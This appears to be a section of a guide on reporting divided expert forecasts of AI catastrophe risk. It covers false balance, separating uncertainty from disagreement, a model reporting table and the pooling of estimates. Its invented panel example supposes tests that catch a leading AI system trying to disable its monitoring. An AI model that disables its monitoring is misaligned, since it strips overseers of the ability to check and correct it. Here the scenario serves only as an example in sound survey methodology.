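Disclosing a split can mislead readers about its size. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (2025) defines false balance as giving opposing claims equal weight without regard to expertise, evidence or vested interests. Suppose 95 of 100 experts put a risk at 1% and five put it at 50%. Writing "some experts" and "others", as the official AI assessments do, would make the two camps seem equal in size, and so would a chart with one equally large bubble for each. The report should give both numbers, and the chart should have one dot per expert.

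Readers learn from being told how many experts hold a view. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports an experiment with more than 10,000 participants. Telling people how many climate scientists agree corrected their misperceptions of the consensus and slightly changed their beliefs about climate change, but did not directly increase support for public action. A risk assessment is meant to inform, so it is enough that readers come away with a more accurate picture of expert opinion.

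One objection is that the size of a camp measures its support, not whether it is correct. Five experts may have noticed something that 95 missed, or the 95 may all have learned the same mistaken theory. The numbers also depend on who answered. A camp that makes up 10% of a field will make up 25% of the responses if its members are three times as likely as others to reply. Chance also matters. If two of 40 randomly sampled experts belong to a camp, the 95% confidence interval for that camp's share of the field runs from 0.6% to 17%.

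The objection is right about what the numbers mean, but it doesn't justify leaving them out, because readers would then have to guess them. A report can print the numbers alongside an explanation of how the organisers found the experts, and avoid phrases such as "95% likely to be right". It also shouldn't leave out a camp just because it is small. In the example, the mean of the 100 answers is 3.45%, and the five dissenters contribute 2.5 percentage points of that, or 72%. Whether their reasoning is sound could matter more to a decision than any disagreement among the other 95.

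### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (AI Impacts, 2024), Adamczewski proposes reporting experts' uncertainty and their disagreement separately. The proposal uses the 2023 AI Impacts survey's questions about when machines will be able to do all human work.

Adamczewski's suggested summary first shows uncertainty by giving two dates for the median expert, who considers the event 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. It then shows disagreement by giving the range of probabilities for the middle half of experts, which is 1% to 60% for 2048 and 25% to 100% for 2103.

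The proposed chart also replaces a 95% confidence interval for the average with a shaded band for the middle half of the individual forecasts. The confidence interval shows how precisely the survey measured the average, so it gets narrower as more people answer, even if they disagree as much as before. A casual reader could therefore mistake a large sample for agreement. A band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the whole chart.

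But a band for the middle half doesn't show whether there are two camps. For the fictional agency's panel, it would run from 1% to 50%. Adamczewski's own charts for the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100 show one large cluster of probabilities near zero and another near 100%, which a shaded band would hide.

Even those clusters may not be separate camps, because a single wide hump of predicted dates can produce them. If each expert is fairly sure of their own date, most will give a probability near zero or near 100% for any year in the middle of the hump. The wording of the question also matters. People whom the survey asked for the probability by a given year gave later forecasts than those it asked for the year at a given probability. A report should therefore plot the answers in the form the experts gave them, with a separate plot for each version of the question.

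For the shortest summaries, Adamczewski recommends saying only that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. That range conveys the experts' uncertainty but not their disagreement. When experts fall into two camps, it would be better to report the disagreement and leave out the uncertainty, because someone who knows only that the answers lie between 1% and 50% has missed the most important result, which is that there are two camps.

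Adamczewski also wants a single headline result, since readers will pick one anyway. Of 20 academic articles that cited the 2023 survey, seven quoted at least one of its two dates for full automation. Six gave only the earlier date, from the question about tasks, and one also gave the later date, from the question about occupations. Seven articles are a small sample, but the concern is reasonable. For a divided panel, the headline can be one sentence that reports both camps' views, so that readers don't have to choose between two results.

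### What the report should contain

The table shows how the agency could report its panel on one page. The split, the employers and the warning sign come from earlier examples, and the other details are invented to complete the record.

| Item | The agency's entry |
|---|---|
| Exact question | "What is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that AI will cause an event that kills more than a million people before 2050?" |
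| Sample and response | The agency invited 25 experts it knew of, and ten answered (40%) |
| Raw answers | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 50, 50, 50 and 50%, with a dot for each expert on a chart |
| Camps | Six experts with a median of 1%, four with a median of 50%, and nobody in between |
| Within-expert uncertainty | Typical range of 0.1–5% in the low camp and 15–80% in the high camp |
| Subgroups | Three of five lab experts and one of five university experts are in the high camp; randomly assigned labels would give a gap at least this large 52% of the time |
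| Change between rounds | Nobody changed camp in three rounds over six months |
| Main reasons | The low camp expects AI systems to remain tools; the high camp expects them to pursue goals of their own |
| Evidence that would change estimates | Tests catch a leading AI system trying to disable its monitoring within two years. The low camp gives this a 20% chance and would then raise its estimate to 4%; the high camp gives it an 80% chance and would lower its estimate to 30% if it didn't happen |

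The exact question includes the answer format, which can greatly change the results. Bouchard cites a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute survey about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but one in 15 million when they gave a "1 in X" chance after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. These answers differ by a factor of 750,000. Labels also need their full definitions. Bouchard thought that even LEAP's "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress, and one of the report's authors replied that other people thought AI had already reached it.

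On the chart, a horizontal line through each dot can show that expert's range. The length of the lines then shows how uncertain the experts are, and the distance between the dots shows how much they disagree. A second chart on a log-odds scale can spread out the low answers.

The agency should list every subgroup comparison it made, including those that found no difference, as LEAP's report did for its professions. But on a panel of ten, a detailed breakdown could reveal who gave which answer. An agency that promised anonymity may have to publish less, and should say so.

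Each camp should approve the description of its own reasoning before publication. Short labels help readers, but they can exaggerate how much a camp's members have in common, as Field's "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" may do.

The agency can also check whether the last entry is consistent. If the low camp has a 20% chance of moving to 4%, its estimate must otherwise fall to 0.25%, because 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.25% is 1%. The high camp's estimate must rise to 55% if the tests do catch such a system. An expert who gives inconsistent figures has probably misread one of the questions, and the agency should ask again before publishing the figures.

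Real answers rarely split this cleanly. If three more experts had answered 10%, 15% and 25%, the agency should report that three experts fell between the camps instead of assigning them to one. If there is no good evidence of a second peak, it should describe the answers as a wide spread and leave out the row on camps.

### Rewriting "experts put the risk at 20%"

The agency's original summary said that experts put the risk at about 20%, the mean of answers that were all either 1% or 50%. An accurate paragraph could read:

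> The agency asked ten experts how likely AI is to cause an event that kills more than a million people before 2050. Six answered 1% (the low camp) and four answered 50% (the high camp). Three rounds of discussion did not change this. Experts in the low camp typically considered anything from 0.1% to 5% plausible, and those in the high camp anything from 15% to 80%. The low camp expects AI systems to remain tools, while the high camp expects them to pursue goals of their own. More lab experts than university experts were in the high camp, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The agency invited 25 experts it knew of, so the six-to-four split may not reflect opinion in the field. Both camps say they would revise their estimates depending on whether tests in the next two years show a leading AI system trying to disable its monitoring.

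For a summary, one sentence is enough:

> Six of ten experts gave a 1% chance that AI will cause an event that kills more than a million people before 2050, and the other four gave a 50% chance.

This sentence leaves out the reasons and the response rate, but a reader can't mistake it for agreement on 20%. The phrase "ten experts" is harder than "experts" to quote as the opinion of a whole profession. The split comes before either number, so someone who quotes only the beginning will still report a disagreement.

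### When one number is enough

A single number is a fair summary if the experts' answers cluster reasonably closely around one value. It is also useful for testing a pooling rule by scoring a panel's forecasts on many questions whose answers will become known.

A pooled number can still help with a decision when the panel is divided. In the earlier example, the agency should pay for protection if the risk is above 10%. It may use the mean of 20.6% to make that decision if it names the pooling rule, explains the weights and prints both camps' estimates beside the result.

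The agency should also say how far the weights would have to change to reverse the decision. If w is the weight on the high camp's estimate, the pooled risk is 1% + 49% × w, which exceeds 10% when w is above 18%. A minister who thinks the high camp has a one-in-four chance of being right would pay for protection, and one who gives it a one-in-ten chance would not. Both ministers can use the calculation without accepting the agency's weights.

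The wording has to make clear that the agency calculated the number. It is accurate to write "The mean of the ten answers is 20.6%" but not "Experts put the risk at 20.6%", because no expert gave that figure.
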